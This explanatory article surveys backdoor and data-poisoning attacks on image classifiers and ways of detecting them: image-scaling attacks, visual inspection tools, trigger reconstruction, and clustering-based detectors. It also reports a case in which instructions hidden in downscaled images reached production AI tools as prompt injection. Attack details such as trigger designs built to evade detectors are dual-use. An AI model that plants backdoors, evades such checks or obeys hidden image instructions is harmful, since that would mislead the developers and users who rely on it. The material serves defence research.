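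Kelly and colleagues then explained the attack, described the dots it leaves behind, and asked participants to pick out the altered images from a set of seven. On average, participants marked 57.29% of the three altered images and 37.11% of the four clean ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.5, which is better than guessing but well below the students' overall results in *Hide and Seek*. The researchers had deliberately paired contrasting pictures, which makes the dots stand out, so a better-matched pair would probably be harder to detect. The quiz had only seven images, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

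The task would have been much easier with the shrunken copies. A picture labelled "dog" that turns into a cat when shrunk is obviously mislabelled, so the viewer doesn't need to find any dots. The remedy is to inspect the exact array of numbers that the model receives after resizing, cropping and any other preprocessing. A developer can save this array as an image in a lossless format and enlarge it for viewing. If the software crops images at random during training, several versions are worth saving. An ordinary thumbnail is not a safe substitute, because the viewing program may shrink the picture to a different size or by a different method.

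Developers can also prevent the attack by choosing a shrinking method that averages all the pixels. In the example above, each pixel would then contribute 1% of the result, so turning one from black to white would change it by only about 2.6 levels. To have a large effect, an attacker would have to change much of the block, which would be visible at full size. The methods that Quiring and colleagues treat as vulnerable include three common ones in the software libraries OpenCV and TensorFlow, but only the simplest one in Pillow. Pictures that are already the right size need no shrinking, so they avoid the problem.

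Averaging doesn't reveal that an attack has taken place, so Quiring and colleagues tested ways of detecting altered files, using equal numbers of altered and clean images. One method was to shrink each picture, enlarge it again and compare it with the original. This was right for 98.5% of images when the attack replaced the whole picture, but for only 49.7%, no better than guessing, when the attack added a small trigger.

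A program that looked for the regular spacing of the altered pixels correctly classified 99.9% of images when the attack replaced the whole picture and 89.8% when it added a small black square. About 1% of clean images caused false alarms, so the program detected about 81% of the images with the black square. Accuracy fell to 78.8% for a small multicoloured trigger, and attackers who knew about the program could partly hide the regular spacing. Looking at the shrunken copies is therefore still worthwhile. The black square covers only about 0.4% of the picture, but it appears as a solid shape in the corner once the picture is shrunk.

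Current AI products have the same weakness. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures containing written instructions that become visible only after shrinking. Several products, including Google's Gemini command-line tool, passed these instructions to the model. The attack depends on the same mismatch, but it is not a backdoor because it needs no poisoned training data. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* adds that some users never see the shrunken picture. According to Daily Security Review's *Image-Scaling Prompt Injection Exposes Hidden Risks in AI Systems*, Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploaded images and, where shrinking is necessary, showing users exactly what the model will receive.

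Transparency can cause a similar mismatch. Xia and Chen examined 100 vision models in *AlphaDog* and found that 98 discard an image's transparency information, which viewing programs use.

Greyscale conversion doesn't correct either mismatch. Shrinking selects or averages pixels, while conversion combines the three colour values within each pixel, so doing them in either order gives the same result apart from small effects such as rounding. A hidden cat is still there after conversion, but in grey. The transparency problem mainly affects pictures and areas that are already grey, which conversion leaves unchanged. At full size, conversion may make the scattered dots easier or harder to see, depending on their colours, but a reviewer who has the shrunken copy doesn't need to find them.

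## Inspecting processed images: channels, difference maps, spectra and heat maps

A reviewer can miss a faint pattern even when looking at the exact image the model receives. Software can process the image to make such a pattern easier to see. Greyscale conversion and several other methods need only the image, but the most revealing methods need either the untampered original or the model itself.

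### Separate channels and stretched contrast

The simplest alternative to greyscale is to show the red, green and blue values as three separate grey pictures. Unlike luma conversion, this keeps all three values, so a change in one channel cannot cancel out a change in another. The table shows how far some patches would differ from their backgrounds, in levels out of 255. The last row shows a faint colour change that almost disappears in luma.

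| Patch or change | Red picture | Green picture | Blue picture | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure red on a grey of 76 | 179 lighter | 76 darker | 76 darker | 0 |
| Pure yellow on pure red | 0 | 255 lighter | 0 | 150 lighter |
| Pure yellow on white | 0 | 0 | 255 darker | 29 darker |
| Change of (+8, −4, 0) | 8 lighter | 4 darker | 0 | 0 |

On a pure red sign, the yellow square is invisible in the red and blue pictures but very clear in the green one. A reviewer therefore has to look at all three, which triples the work. Faint changes also remain hard to spot, since a change of 8 levels is no easier to see in the red picture than anywhere else.

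Subtracting one channel from another can make faint colour changes easier to see, because it removes much of the scene. If green is subtracted from red, a change of (+8, −4, 0) becomes a difference of 12 levels against a flatter background. Equal changes to red, green and blue cancel out, so subtraction removes the brightness noise that greyscale keeps. No published study appears to have measured how often people find triggers with either channel view.

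Contrast stretching enlarges faint differences by spreading the values in a picture over the full range:

new value = 255 × (old value − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

In a patch of sky with values from 180 to 205, stretching the contrast multiplies every difference by about 10, so a step of 4 levels becomes a step of about 41. But a whole photograph usually contains some pixels close to black and others close to white, and stretching it changes almost nothing, so the reviewer has to crop a plain area first. Stretching also enlarges camera grain and JPEG compression marks, which makes clean images look suspicious too. Cropping and stretching a few trusted images from the same source in the same way shows how much grain is normal. Stretching helps little in busy areas such as fur or leaves, where the values already vary widely.

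### Frequency spectra

A frequency spectrum shows how much coarse and fine detail a picture contains. Like JPEG compression, it treats the picture as a mixture of coarse and fine waves. Coarse waves account for gradual changes, such as a sky that gets paler towards the horizon, while fine waves account for sharp edges and texture. The spectrum is usually drawn as a heat map, with the coarsest waves at the top left and the finest at the bottom right. In ordinary photographs the coarse waves dominate, and waves that are twice as fine are on average only about a quarter as strong.

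Many triggers disturb this pattern. A white square on a dark background makes the pixel values jump abruptly, and only fine waves can produce such a jump. Adding a trigger to a picture adds the trigger's spectrum to the picture's. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, compared clean images with images carrying eight kinds of trigger, including patches, a watermark, a blended picture and faint noise. All eight added strong fine waves. Blending did so because combining two unrelated images makes neighbouring pixels less alike.

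Their heat maps make the difference obvious, but each one averages 1,000 or 10,000 images that all carry the trigger. A reviewer who averaged a class in which 9% of the images were poisoned would see only about 9% of the effect. The spectrum of a single image is harder to read, because grass and gravel also contain many fine waves.

Zeng and colleagues trained a program to read individual spectra, using clean images and copies altered in general ways, such as by adding random blocks, noise or shadows. On average, the program detected 98.5% of the test images with triggers, although none of those triggers had appeared in its training. The false alarm rates in the table follow from the paper's accuracy figures because half of the test images were clean.

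| Test images | Images used to train the program | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 90.5–100% | 2.3% |
| German traffic signs | German traffic signs | 92.6–100% | 12.1% |
| Faces of public figures | Faces of public figures | 96.9–100% | 1.4% (12.1% for one trigger) |
| German traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | 96.2–100% | 63% |
| German traffic signs | CIFAR-10, then 100 clean signs and 100 altered copies | 45.7–100% | 9–17% |

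The average of 98.5% covers only the first three rows, where the program had learned from clean images similar to the ones it was checking. A program trained on CIFAR-10 flagged almost two thirds of the clean traffic signs. A little extra training on signs cut these false alarms sharply, but detection of the blended picture fell from 96.2% to 45.7%. A developer without trusted images of the right kind can expect results well below 98.5%.

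The spectrum made the triggers much easier for software to detect. A comparable program given the ordinary CIFAR-10 pixels instead of the spectrum found between 0% and 72% of the altered images, depending on the trigger.

Zeng and colleagues also showed that a trigger doesn't need fine waves. They designed a smooth one that had an attack success rate of 97.25% with 10% of the training images poisoned. After further training on one smoothed pattern, the program recognised that pattern but missed others. Training on the strongest smooth trigger worked better. The program then had an accuracy of 82.49% on that trigger and detected 89.37% of the images with simpler smoothed patterns that it had not seen before.

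Later attackers also designed triggers around the spectrum. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) presents one such trigger and two defences that alter the spectrum of incoming images. *Stealthy Low-frequency Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2023) presents a trigger that removes fine detail instead of adding it. A spectrum with too few fine waves might therefore be a clue, but a slightly out-of-focus photograph has a similar spectrum.

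### Difference maps

A reviewer who has the original image does not have to guess what a natural picture should look like. A difference map subtracts the original from the suspect image, pixel by pixel, and multiplies the result. If the trigger changes a value from 120 to 124, the difference of 4 multiplied by 20 becomes 80, a dark grey that is easy to see because every unchanged pixel stays black. At this multiplier, any change of 13 or more reaches the maximum of 255, so moderate and strong changes look the same.

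Difference maps show every kind of trigger. A patch appears as a small shape, noise as grain, a warp as thin lines along the outlines of objects, and a colour filter as brightness across most of the frame. Attack papers often print these maps, which show what changed but not how noticeable the change was. Zeng and colleagues, for example, multiplied their smooth trigger by five to make it visible on the page.

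The method fails if the two copies differ for reasons unrelated to a trigger. Resaving a photograph as a JPEG, or resizing it, changes pixels all over the picture, and multiplying by 20 amplifies these changes too, which can hide a faint trigger.

A difference map requires the original image, which a defender seldom has. An attacker who contributes an altered photograph has no reason to publish the untouched version, and pictures collected from the internet usually have no recorded history. Developers who have trusted copies of every image can train on those, and a program can compare the files and list every altered image without anyone looking at a map. The map can still show a reviewer what the trigger looks like, so that they can search for the same pattern in images that have no trusted copy.

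Subtracting a blurred copy of the suspect image from the image itself is a poor substitute for subtracting a clean original. It brings out fine patterns, but it also keeps natural edges and removes most of a smooth trigger.

### Heat maps of the model's decision

A developer who has the model can use software to see which parts of a picture influenced the model's answer. The best-known method is Grad-CAM. Late in an image network, many small grids record where the network has detected various features. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a chosen class would rise if the values in each grid rose, and uses the result as that grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero, and enlarges the result into a heat map to lay over the picture. In a typical ResNet that receives pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, each grid has only 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers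 32 by 32 pixels. The heat map can therefore show which corner contains a small patch, but not the patch's shape.

On a stop sign with a patch, a clean network's heat map should cover the sign, while a backdoored network's should move to the patch. Abad and colleagues saw this shift in three of the four types of network they examined, using a black square in the top left corner of enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures as the trigger. The fourth network, AlexNet, responded to the whole picture, but it had also learned the backdoor poorly. On pictures without the square, the backdoored networks' heat maps looked much like those of clean networks. Grad-CAM heat maps are therefore little help to someone who has only clean pictures.

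A trigger that varies from image to image is harder to expose. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) applied Grad-CAM to traffic signs altered by three earlier attacks, and the heat maps clearly showed the triggers. When the paper tested its own attack, in which each trigger works only on the image it was made for, the highlighted area spread across the image. The paper suggests that the network has to match the trigger to the rest of the image, so both matter equally to its decision. Triggers that cover the whole image, such as a colour filter, pose a similar problem because there is no single place to highlight.

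All of this evidence consists of example pictures, and a test with measurements was less favourable. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran 16 heat-map tools on images containing a known patch and measured how well the highlighted area matched it. Most of the tools did little or no better than an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using the model. The patches had blurred edges, which should have put the edge detector at a disadvantage. A reviewer can reasonably follow up a heat map that highlights an unexpected part of a picture, but an ordinary-looking heat map is weak evidence that the picture is clean.

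### Reconstructed triggers shown to people

A developer who suspects a model has a backdoor but has no images carrying the trigger can try to reconstruct the trigger from the model. Software starts with a clean picture and searches for a change that makes the model give a different answer. In a backdoored model, a pattern resembling the trigger is an efficient way to change the answer, so it may appear in the result. However, an ordinary search produces mostly meaningless noise.

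*Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) made the results easier to interpret. The researchers added random noise to many copies of the picture, cleaned each copy with a denoising program and averaged the model's answers. Small, meaningless changes have little effect on this average, so the search has to make larger changes that people can recognise. For poisoned models, these changes often included dense spots of colour, which were much rarer for clean models.

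The study tested the method on 15 people with a computer science background who knew the basics of machine learning but were not familiar with backdoors. The participants judged whether each of 50 classifiers was clean or poisoned. The classifiers came from TrojAI, a public collection for testing backdoor defences. Five participants saw the smoothed reconstructions, five saw ordinary ones, and five saw heat maps of clean pictures. The two groups with reconstructions could also make a patch from any suspicious area, paste it onto other pictures and see whether the classifier's answers changed.

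| What participants saw | Classifiers judged correctly | Success of chosen patches on poisoned models | Success of chosen patches on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed reconstructions | 89% | 97% | 6% |
| Ordinary reconstructions | 68% | 80% | 5% |
| Heat maps of clean pictures | 52% | – | – |
| No viewer, patches cut at random | – | 8% | 3% |

If about half of the classifiers were poisoned, the heat-map group did no better than guessing, which is understandable because their pictures did not contain a trigger. They also had no way to test their suspicions, so comparing them with the reconstruction groups doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures. Comparing the two kinds of reconstruction is fairer, and the gap of 21 percentage points is large. But with five people in each group, one unusually good or careless participant could have shifted a group's result by several points.

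The classifiers in this test had the simplest triggers in the collection, coloured polygons. Sun and colleagues left out filter triggers because their method looks for local patches. They also tried a black-and-white trigger on a classifier that told pandas from aeroplanes. No coloured spots appeared, and the only visible hint was that black areas tended to have straight edges. The researchers still found patches that worked, but they had far more experience than their participants. The colour of the spots was the main clue for the colourful triggers, so converting these reconstructions to greyscale would probably make them harder for viewers to interpret.

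People have more difficulty with a wider range of triggers. Casper and colleagues planted 12 backdoors in a network trained on ImageNet. The triggers were four patches, four visual styles that covered the whole picture (such as wood grain) and four everyday objects (such as a fork). No single reconstruction tool helped people identify the triggers more than half of the time. In a later competition, teams tried to help paid online workers find such triggers. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a new record on the earlier test but concludes that it is still difficult to help people reliably diagnose backdoors.

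### Whether a program could do the looking

Sun and colleagues argue that the method needs a person. Training a model takes so much time and money that an hour of inspection adds little, and an attacker could design a trigger to fool any program that picks out suspicious areas. Their results support part of this argument, because patches cut at random almost never worked and patches chosen by people usually did. But the final decision depended on whether the patch changed the model's answers, and a program can check that. Success rates were 97% on poisoned models and 6% on clean ones, so a simple threshold would separate most poisoned models from clean ones.

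Sun and Kolter's later method, described in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, doesn't require someone to choose the patch. It reconstructs a trigger from one clean picture by a similar kind of averaging. They tested it on four backdoored classifiers with triggers ranging from a large polygon to a single pixel. In the version without a denoising program, the reconstructed patterns had average success rates between 88% and 99.5%. Three earlier methods, also limited to one picture, reached no more than 43%. The reconstructed patterns also often appeared in the right place, such as the top left corner for the single pixel.

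The program then applies each reconstructed pattern to other clean pictures. A pattern made for the attacker's target class changes the model's answer on most of them, while a pattern made for an ordinary class rarely does. This test identified the target class in all four classifiers without anyone looking at the patterns. However, all four classifiers contained a backdoor, so the experiment gives no false alarm rate for clean models. It also covered only patch triggers, and Sun and Kolter leave detection itself to future work.

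Automatic interpretations of reconstructed triggers can be wrong. Neural Cleanse, an older program, reconstructs the smallest effective pattern for each class and treats an unusually small one as a sign of a backdoor. Abad and colleagues tested it on four networks with a green square as the trigger. It identified the backdoor and its target class in two networks, flagged a third but named the wrong class, and missed the fourth. With warping as the trigger, it flagged two networks but did not name the correct class for either.

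With most of these signals, a program can tell whether an image or model is suspicious at least as well as a person can. It can compare files, measure fine waves and test patches thousands of times. People are more useful for working out what a suspicious pattern is. In 2023, Casper and colleagues tested whether CLIP, a program that matches pictures to descriptions, could identify the reconstructed triggers, and it did worse than the human participants. Newer programs may do as well as people.

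Someone also has to decide whether an association that a program has found is a backdoor. Casper and colleagues point out that any network trained on ImageNet will learn to associate forks with food. In one of their poisoned networks, a fork made the model answer "cicada". Both associations can strongly affect a model's answers, and a person needs some background knowledge about forks and insects to recognise that only the second is suspicious.

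## Automated detection of poisoned training data

Reconstructing a trigger can show what a backdoor responds to, but a developer who wants a clean model also needs to find the training images that created the backdoor. Software can often find them even when the trigger is too faint for people to see. A backdoor works only if the network responds to the trigger in the same way across images. That response is often detectable in feature space, where the network represents each image as a list of numbers.

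When the training data includes a stop sign with a yellow square labelled "speed limit", the poisoned network classifies both that image and a real speed-limit sign as "speed limit". It responds to the octagon and the square in the first image, and to the printed digits in the second. Training strengthens any signal that helps the network reproduce the labels, so a faint pattern in the pixels can become a large difference in the network's features.

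### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, introduced one of the earliest methods based on this difference. They train a network on the suspect images, pass every training image through it and record the values in the last layer before the decision. For each class, they compress these values to ten numbers per image and split the images into two groups with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping nearby points. If the class contains poisoned images, most of those images should end up in one group.

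However, k-means produces two groups whether or not the class contains poison, so the developer needs a way to tell whether either group is poisoned. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without one group and see how the new network classified that group. It gave most images in a clean group their existing label, but assigned most images in a poisoned group to their original class, so the developer also learns the correct label.

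Comparing group sizes is quicker because it needs no retraining. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the groups usually contained about 15% and 85% of the images. Clean classes split more evenly, but one split 30–70. A traffic-sign class in which 30% of the images were poisoned split 29–71, so comparing sizes alone could not have distinguished these two classes.

With 10% of each class of MNIST digits poisoned, Chen and colleagues' method correctly sorted 99.97% of the images into poisoned and clean. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, worse than calling every image clean. On US traffic signs with a trigger like a Post-it note, the method made no mistakes when 15% or 33% of the images in the class were poisoned. The researchers did not test lower rates on these signs because they could not plant the backdoor with 10% or less.

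The method also makes visual inspection easier. The researchers shrank all the images in a suspect group and arranged them in a mosaic. The mosaic for one group labelled "speed limit" showed stop signs with a square on them, which a reviewer can recognise at a glance. For digits, averaging the images in a group also worked, and the average of one group labelled "0" looked like a 9.

### Spectral signatures

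Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each image a score instead of dividing a class into groups. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect images and record the features of every image in one class.
2. Subtract the average of the class from each image's features. This is called centring.
3. Find the direction in feature space along which the centred features vary most.
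4. Measure how far each image lies along that direction, and square the result.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, repeat for the other classes and train a new network.

If v is the direction of greatest variation, written as a list of numbers with a total length of 1, the score is:

score = ((features − class average) · v)²

The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. An invented class of eight images with two features each is enough to show the calculation, though real networks may use hundreds or thousands of features. The class average is (50, 40), and the direction of greatest variation is (0.8, 0.6).

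| Image | Features | After centring | Distance from average | Position along v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | (24, 58) | (−26, 18) | 31.6 | −10 | 100 |
| B, clean | (60, 10) | (10, −30) | 31.6 | −10 | 100 |
| C, clean | (35, 35) | (−15, −5) | 15.8 | −15 | 225 |
| D, clean | (41, 27) | (−9, −13) | 15.8 | −15 | 225 |
| E, clean | (40, 45) | (−10, 5) | 11.2 | −5 | 25 |
| F, clean | (52, 29) | (2, −11) | 11.2 | −5 | 25 |
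| G, poisoned | (71, 62) | (21, 22) | 30.4 | 30 | 900 |
| H, poisoned | (77, 54) | (27, 14) | 30.4 | 30 | 900 |

For image G, the position is 21 × 0.8 + 22 × 0.6 = 30, and its square is 900. Images A and B are slightly farther from the average than the poisoned images, so a program that used only distance would remove them first. G and H get the highest scores because the trigger moved both in the same direction.

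To set the number of images to remove, Tran and colleagues ask the developer for an upper limit on the number of poisoned images and multiply it by one and a half. With a limit of two, the program would remove three images here: G, H and either C or D.

Tests of the method used CIFAR-10 images, with single pixels or small X and L shapes as triggers. Each test added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. In the main tests, which used a ResNet, the method left at most 7 of the 500 poisoned images in the data. With 250, it usually left fewer than 25, but in the worst case it left 57. In one test with a different type of network, VGG, 23 of 500 remained. Even with 57 left, attack success fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

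But the published procedure also removes clean images. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 images from every class, or 3,750 from all of CIFAR-10. If only one class was poisoned, at least 3,500 of them would be clean, a false alarm rate of about 7%.

Tran and colleagues also prove when the method should work. If σ² limits how much the features of either group vary in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class, the two groups are separable when

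(distance between the group averages)² ≥ 6σ² ÷ ε

The theorem's guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart when 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 35σ apart when 0.5% is. The method may work with smaller gaps, because this condition is sufficient but not necessary. A few poisoned images are harder to find than many because they have little influence on the direction of greatest variation. Natural differences within the class may determine that direction instead.

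A faint or tiny trigger can also leave too small a gap between poisoned and clean images. Guo and colleagues note in their survey that the two do not separate well in feature space when the trigger on CIFAR-10 is a single pixel. The spectral signatures method still removed many of these poisoned images, perhaps because finding a shared direction requires less separation than forming two distinct groups.

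### Finding small groups with CCA-UD

Activation clustering works poorly when one group is much smaller than the other. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) introduced CCA-UD, which instead looks for dense areas in feature space. Within each class, it compresses the features of each image to two numbers and counts how many images lie close to that image. It starts a group wherever at least 20 images lie close together. It can find any number of groups of any size, and it treats isolated images as suspicious.

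A clean class may also form several groups, for example if it contains both red and yellow signs. CCA-UD therefore tests how each group's features affect the network's predictions. It averages the group's features and subtracts the average features of some trusted images from the same class. It then adds the difference to the features of trusted images from other classes. If the network assigns enough of those images to the class under inspection, CCA-UD marks the whole group as poisoned.

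For example, suppose trusted bird images average (10, 2, 0) in feature space and a suspect group of bird images averages (10, 2, 9). The difference is (0, 0, 9). If the program adds this difference to an aeroplane image at (3, 11, 0) and the model then classifies the result, (3, 11, 9), as a bird, the third feature probably represents a trigger. Adding the difference from a group of unusual but clean bird images would rarely have this effect.

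The table gives the detection rates for a 3-by-3-pixel square on mislabelled MNIST digits. SCAn and Beatrix are two other programs that compare features with those of trusted images.

| Share of the class poisoned | Activation clustering | SCAn | Beatrix | CCA-UD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0% | 20.7% | 86.8% | 90.8% |
| 5% | 9.9% | 69.6% | 96.7% | 98.9% |
| 9.6% | 39.5% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
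| 18.6% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 35.9% | 0% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 55% | 0% | 0.2% | 99.6% | 100% |

The zero for activation clustering at 35.9% is somewhat misleading, because the method separated the clean and poisoned images almost perfectly. Guo and colleagues judged the two groups by size, and the poisoned group was too large to look suspicious. The retraining test that Chen and colleagues preferred might have identified the poisoned group. When more than half of the class was poisoned, SCAn misclassified the clean images as the poisoned ones and flagged all of them.

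Results for other pictures and triggers were similar. The averages below cover a range of poisoning rates and include only attacks that planted a backdoor. The false alarm rate is for clean images in the poisoned class.

| Images | Trigger and labels | Lowest share of the class poisoned | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Brightness ramp, wrong labels | 3.5% | 97.5% | 5.0% |
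| MNIST digits | Small square, correct labels | 6.9% | 96.6% | 5.0% |
| German traffic signs | Wave pattern, wrong labels | 5% | 96.5% | 5.8% |
| Greyscale clothing pictures | Brightness ramp, correct labels | 6.9% | 100% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small squares and warping, wrong labels | 9.6% | 99.6% | 0.2% |
| Faces | Square, wrong labels | 5% | 98.8% | 0.0% |

Two of these collections contain no colour, so the method does not depend on it. The method also detected warping, which participants in *Hide and Seek* mostly missed.

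Even a 5% false alarm rate can overwhelm a reviewer. If 2.5% of one MNIST class is poisoned, there are about 154 poisoned images among 60,000 clean ones. At the measured rates, CCA-UD would flag about 140 of the poisoned images and 3,000 clean ones, so fewer than one in twenty flagged images would be poisoned. The researchers chose the threshold to give about 5% false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but might miss more poisoned images.

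### Asking people to name groups of images

*Just a little human intelligence feedback!* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes LABOR, a method that combines software with a visual task much easier than searching for triggers. LABOR trains one network on the images and their labels as usual. A second program ignores the labels and groups the images by content, so a stop sign with a yellow square should still join the other stop signs. A person looks at a few images from each group and names the group. LABOR then removes every image whose group name differs from the first network's prediction.

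The person inspecting the images does not need to see the trigger or know that one exists. If 80% of the images in a group belong to the same class, a majority vote on 15 randomly chosen images identifies that class correctly 99.6% of the time. For CIFAR-10, that means looking at about 150 images.

LABOR reduced attack success from 99.67% to 11.70%, close to random guessing, when 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images carried a white square. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 93.01% to 92.70%. When 10% of the images were poisoned by warping, LABOR reduced attack success from 99.32% to 10.13%. Two older defences, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, left attack success above 80% on the same model.

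Luo and colleagues report these results after retraining, but they do not report detection rates. In the white-square test, LABOR removed 5,253 images, although the training set contained only 500 poisoned ones. It therefore removed at least 4,753 clean images, or 9.6% of all the clean ones. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet poisoned with faint noise that differed from image to image, it removed 28,579 of 100,000 images, of which at most 10,000 were poisoned.

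The counts also suggest that LABOR missed some poison. In one test, the researchers poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 (5,000 images), using the next class as the target for each class. LABOR removed only 4,732 images in total, so at least 268 poisoned ones remained. Attack success still fell from 61.84% to 9.61%. LABOR appears to disable these backdoors effectively, but the results don't establish how reliably it identifies individual poisoned images.

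LABOR cannot detect clean-label poisoning because each poisoned image's content matches its label. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using LABOR alongside a program designed to handle such attacks.

A vision-language model, which relates pictures to text, could in principle replace the person who names the groups, or compare every picture with its label directly. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) mentions screening training data for mismatches between images and language in its overview of earlier defences. This should work best on obvious labelling errors, such as stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs, but it would miss a faint trigger in a correctly labelled picture of a bird.

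### Detecting fixed triggers without trusted images

*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) describes a method that needs neither trusted images, as CCA-UD does, nor a person, as LABOR does. The method begins by training several deliberately simple networks on the suspect data. A network with only one or two layers is bad at recognising cats and trucks but can easily learn a fixed pattern, so the images it classifies most confidently are likely to contain the trigger.

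The method takes the 20 images from each class that the network classifies most confidently and finds the pixel that most affects the network's decision. If that pixel matters much more in these images than in those classified least confidently, the method flags the class as suspicious. It then looks for influential pixels whose values hardly vary among the 20 images, combines them into a candidate trigger, and pastes the trigger onto images from other classes to see whether the network's predictions change. If they do, the method trains a small detector for the pattern and uses it to check the training set.

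Looking for pixels that hardly vary works best for opaque triggers. An opaque white square gives its pixels the same value in every poisoned image, so their standard deviation across those images is zero. If the square is blended in at 10% strength, each pixel keeps 90% of its original value, and the standard deviation falls by only 10%. At 50% strength, it falls by half.

The researchers poisoned 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 200 classes. They report only the F1 score, which combines missed images and false alarms:

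F1 = 2 × correct detections ÷ (2 × correct detections + false alarms + missed images)

An F1 score of 100% means the program made no mistakes. A score of 99.3% with 5,000 poisoned images corresponds to about 70 mistakes, but the score doesn't show how many were false alarms. The table compares the new method with ABL, which also needs no trusted images, and with AGPD and SCAn, which had ten trusted images per class.

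| Images and attack | New method | ABL | AGPD | SCAn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one target class, opaque | 99.3% | 81.0% | 91.6% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10, one target class, 10% strength | 93.3% | 68.6% | 90.4% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10, all classes, opaque | 93.6% | 55.8% | 84.9% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, all classes, 10% strength | 56.2% | 14.1% | 70.7% | 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, one target class, opaque | 99.0% | 92.3% | 73.9% | 97.4% |
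| Tiny ImageNet, one target class, 10% strength | 83.1% | 78.0% | 65.0% | 75.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, all classes, opaque | 66.5% | 43.5% | 33.9% | 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, all classes, 10% strength | 0% | 2.8% | 20.8% | 0% |

The new method performed well when the poison targeted only one class, even at 10% strength, but it performed much worse when every class was a target. None of the programs compared could reliably find faint triggers spread over all 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet.

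Aseervatham and colleagues designed the method for triggers that look the same and appear in the same place in every poisoned image. A warp, which has no fixed pixel values, would not fit this assumption. The results also provide little evidence about low poisoning rates, because every test poisoned 10% of the data. The method does help a reviewer by producing a picture of the trigger, and it can outline the matching pixels in each suspect image.

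### Checking images as they arrive

TRIM, a program that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy introduced in September 2026, suits developers who have a finished model but no training images, because it checks only the images that the model receives in use. It divides an image into regions, replaces one region at a time with plausible surroundings and runs the model on each edited copy. If replacing a small region changes the classification, TRIM treats that region as a possible trigger. It then removes all such regions from the original image and runs the model on the result.

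TRIM would replace a yellow square on a stop sign with more of the red sign. A backdoored model should then classify the sign as "stop" instead of "speed limit". TRIM does not require access to the model's internal values or a description of the trigger.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested several kinds of trigger, including blended patterns and triggers scattered over the picture. They report that TRIM lowered the attack success rate to as little as 1.16% and kept accuracy on clean images as high as 87.87%. These are best results, so a developer may not get both in every setting.

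Replacing part of an ordinary object can also change a model's answer, so TRIM ignores large regions to avoid damaging the main object. This could make it miss a large trigger. If an image contains two triggers and the stronger one controls the answer, removing the weaker one doesn't change the answer, so TRIM leaves the weaker one in place.

TRIM prevents a backdoor from working on a particular image, but it leaves the backdoor in the model and cannot clean a dataset before training.

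### Availability poisons are easier to expose

Programs that look for a small group of unusual images may miss an availability poison, because the attacker has often altered every image, leaving no clean majority for comparison. However, the trained network's low accuracy on a few hundred trusted images usually reveals the poison. This sign is weaker when part of the data is clean, as in Huang and colleagues' test with 80% of the images altered.

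Individual altered images should also be fairly easy to find if the developer has examples of both clean and altered images, because even a small network should learn to recognise such noise. Separating altered images from clean ones without these examples is harder.

### What each method assumes

All of these methods depend on some regularity in the attack. The table lists what each one requires and when it is most likely to fail.

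| Method | What it needs | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | A sizeable but minority share of poison, and features that form two groups | Fewer than about 10% of the class poisoned |
| Spectral signatures | An upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and a shared direction in feature space | A wrong limit, or poisoned images that mix with clean ones |
| CCA-UD | Trusted images from every class, and poisoned images that form a group | Too few poisoned images, or no distinct group |
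| LABOR | Wrong labels, good grouping by content, and a person to name the groups | Clean-label poisoning |
| Variance-based method | A fixed trigger in enough images | Moving triggers, or faint ones aimed at every class |
| TRIM | An image with the trigger in a replaceable region | Large triggers, or several in the same image |

Very low poisoning rates are a practical concern because attackers may not need many images. Turner and colleagues found that 75 poisoned images, or about 1.5% of one class, were enough for a simple backdoor on CIFAR-10. The lowest rate in the CCA-UD tests on CIFAR-10 was 9.6% of the class, or about 530 images. CCA-UD did well at 2.5% on digits, but digits are much more uniform than photographs.

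Fewer than 20 poisoned images usually cannot form a group of their own in CCA-UD. CCA-UD flags them as isolated if they lie far from all other images, but if they lie next to clean images, they may join a clean group and barely change its average.

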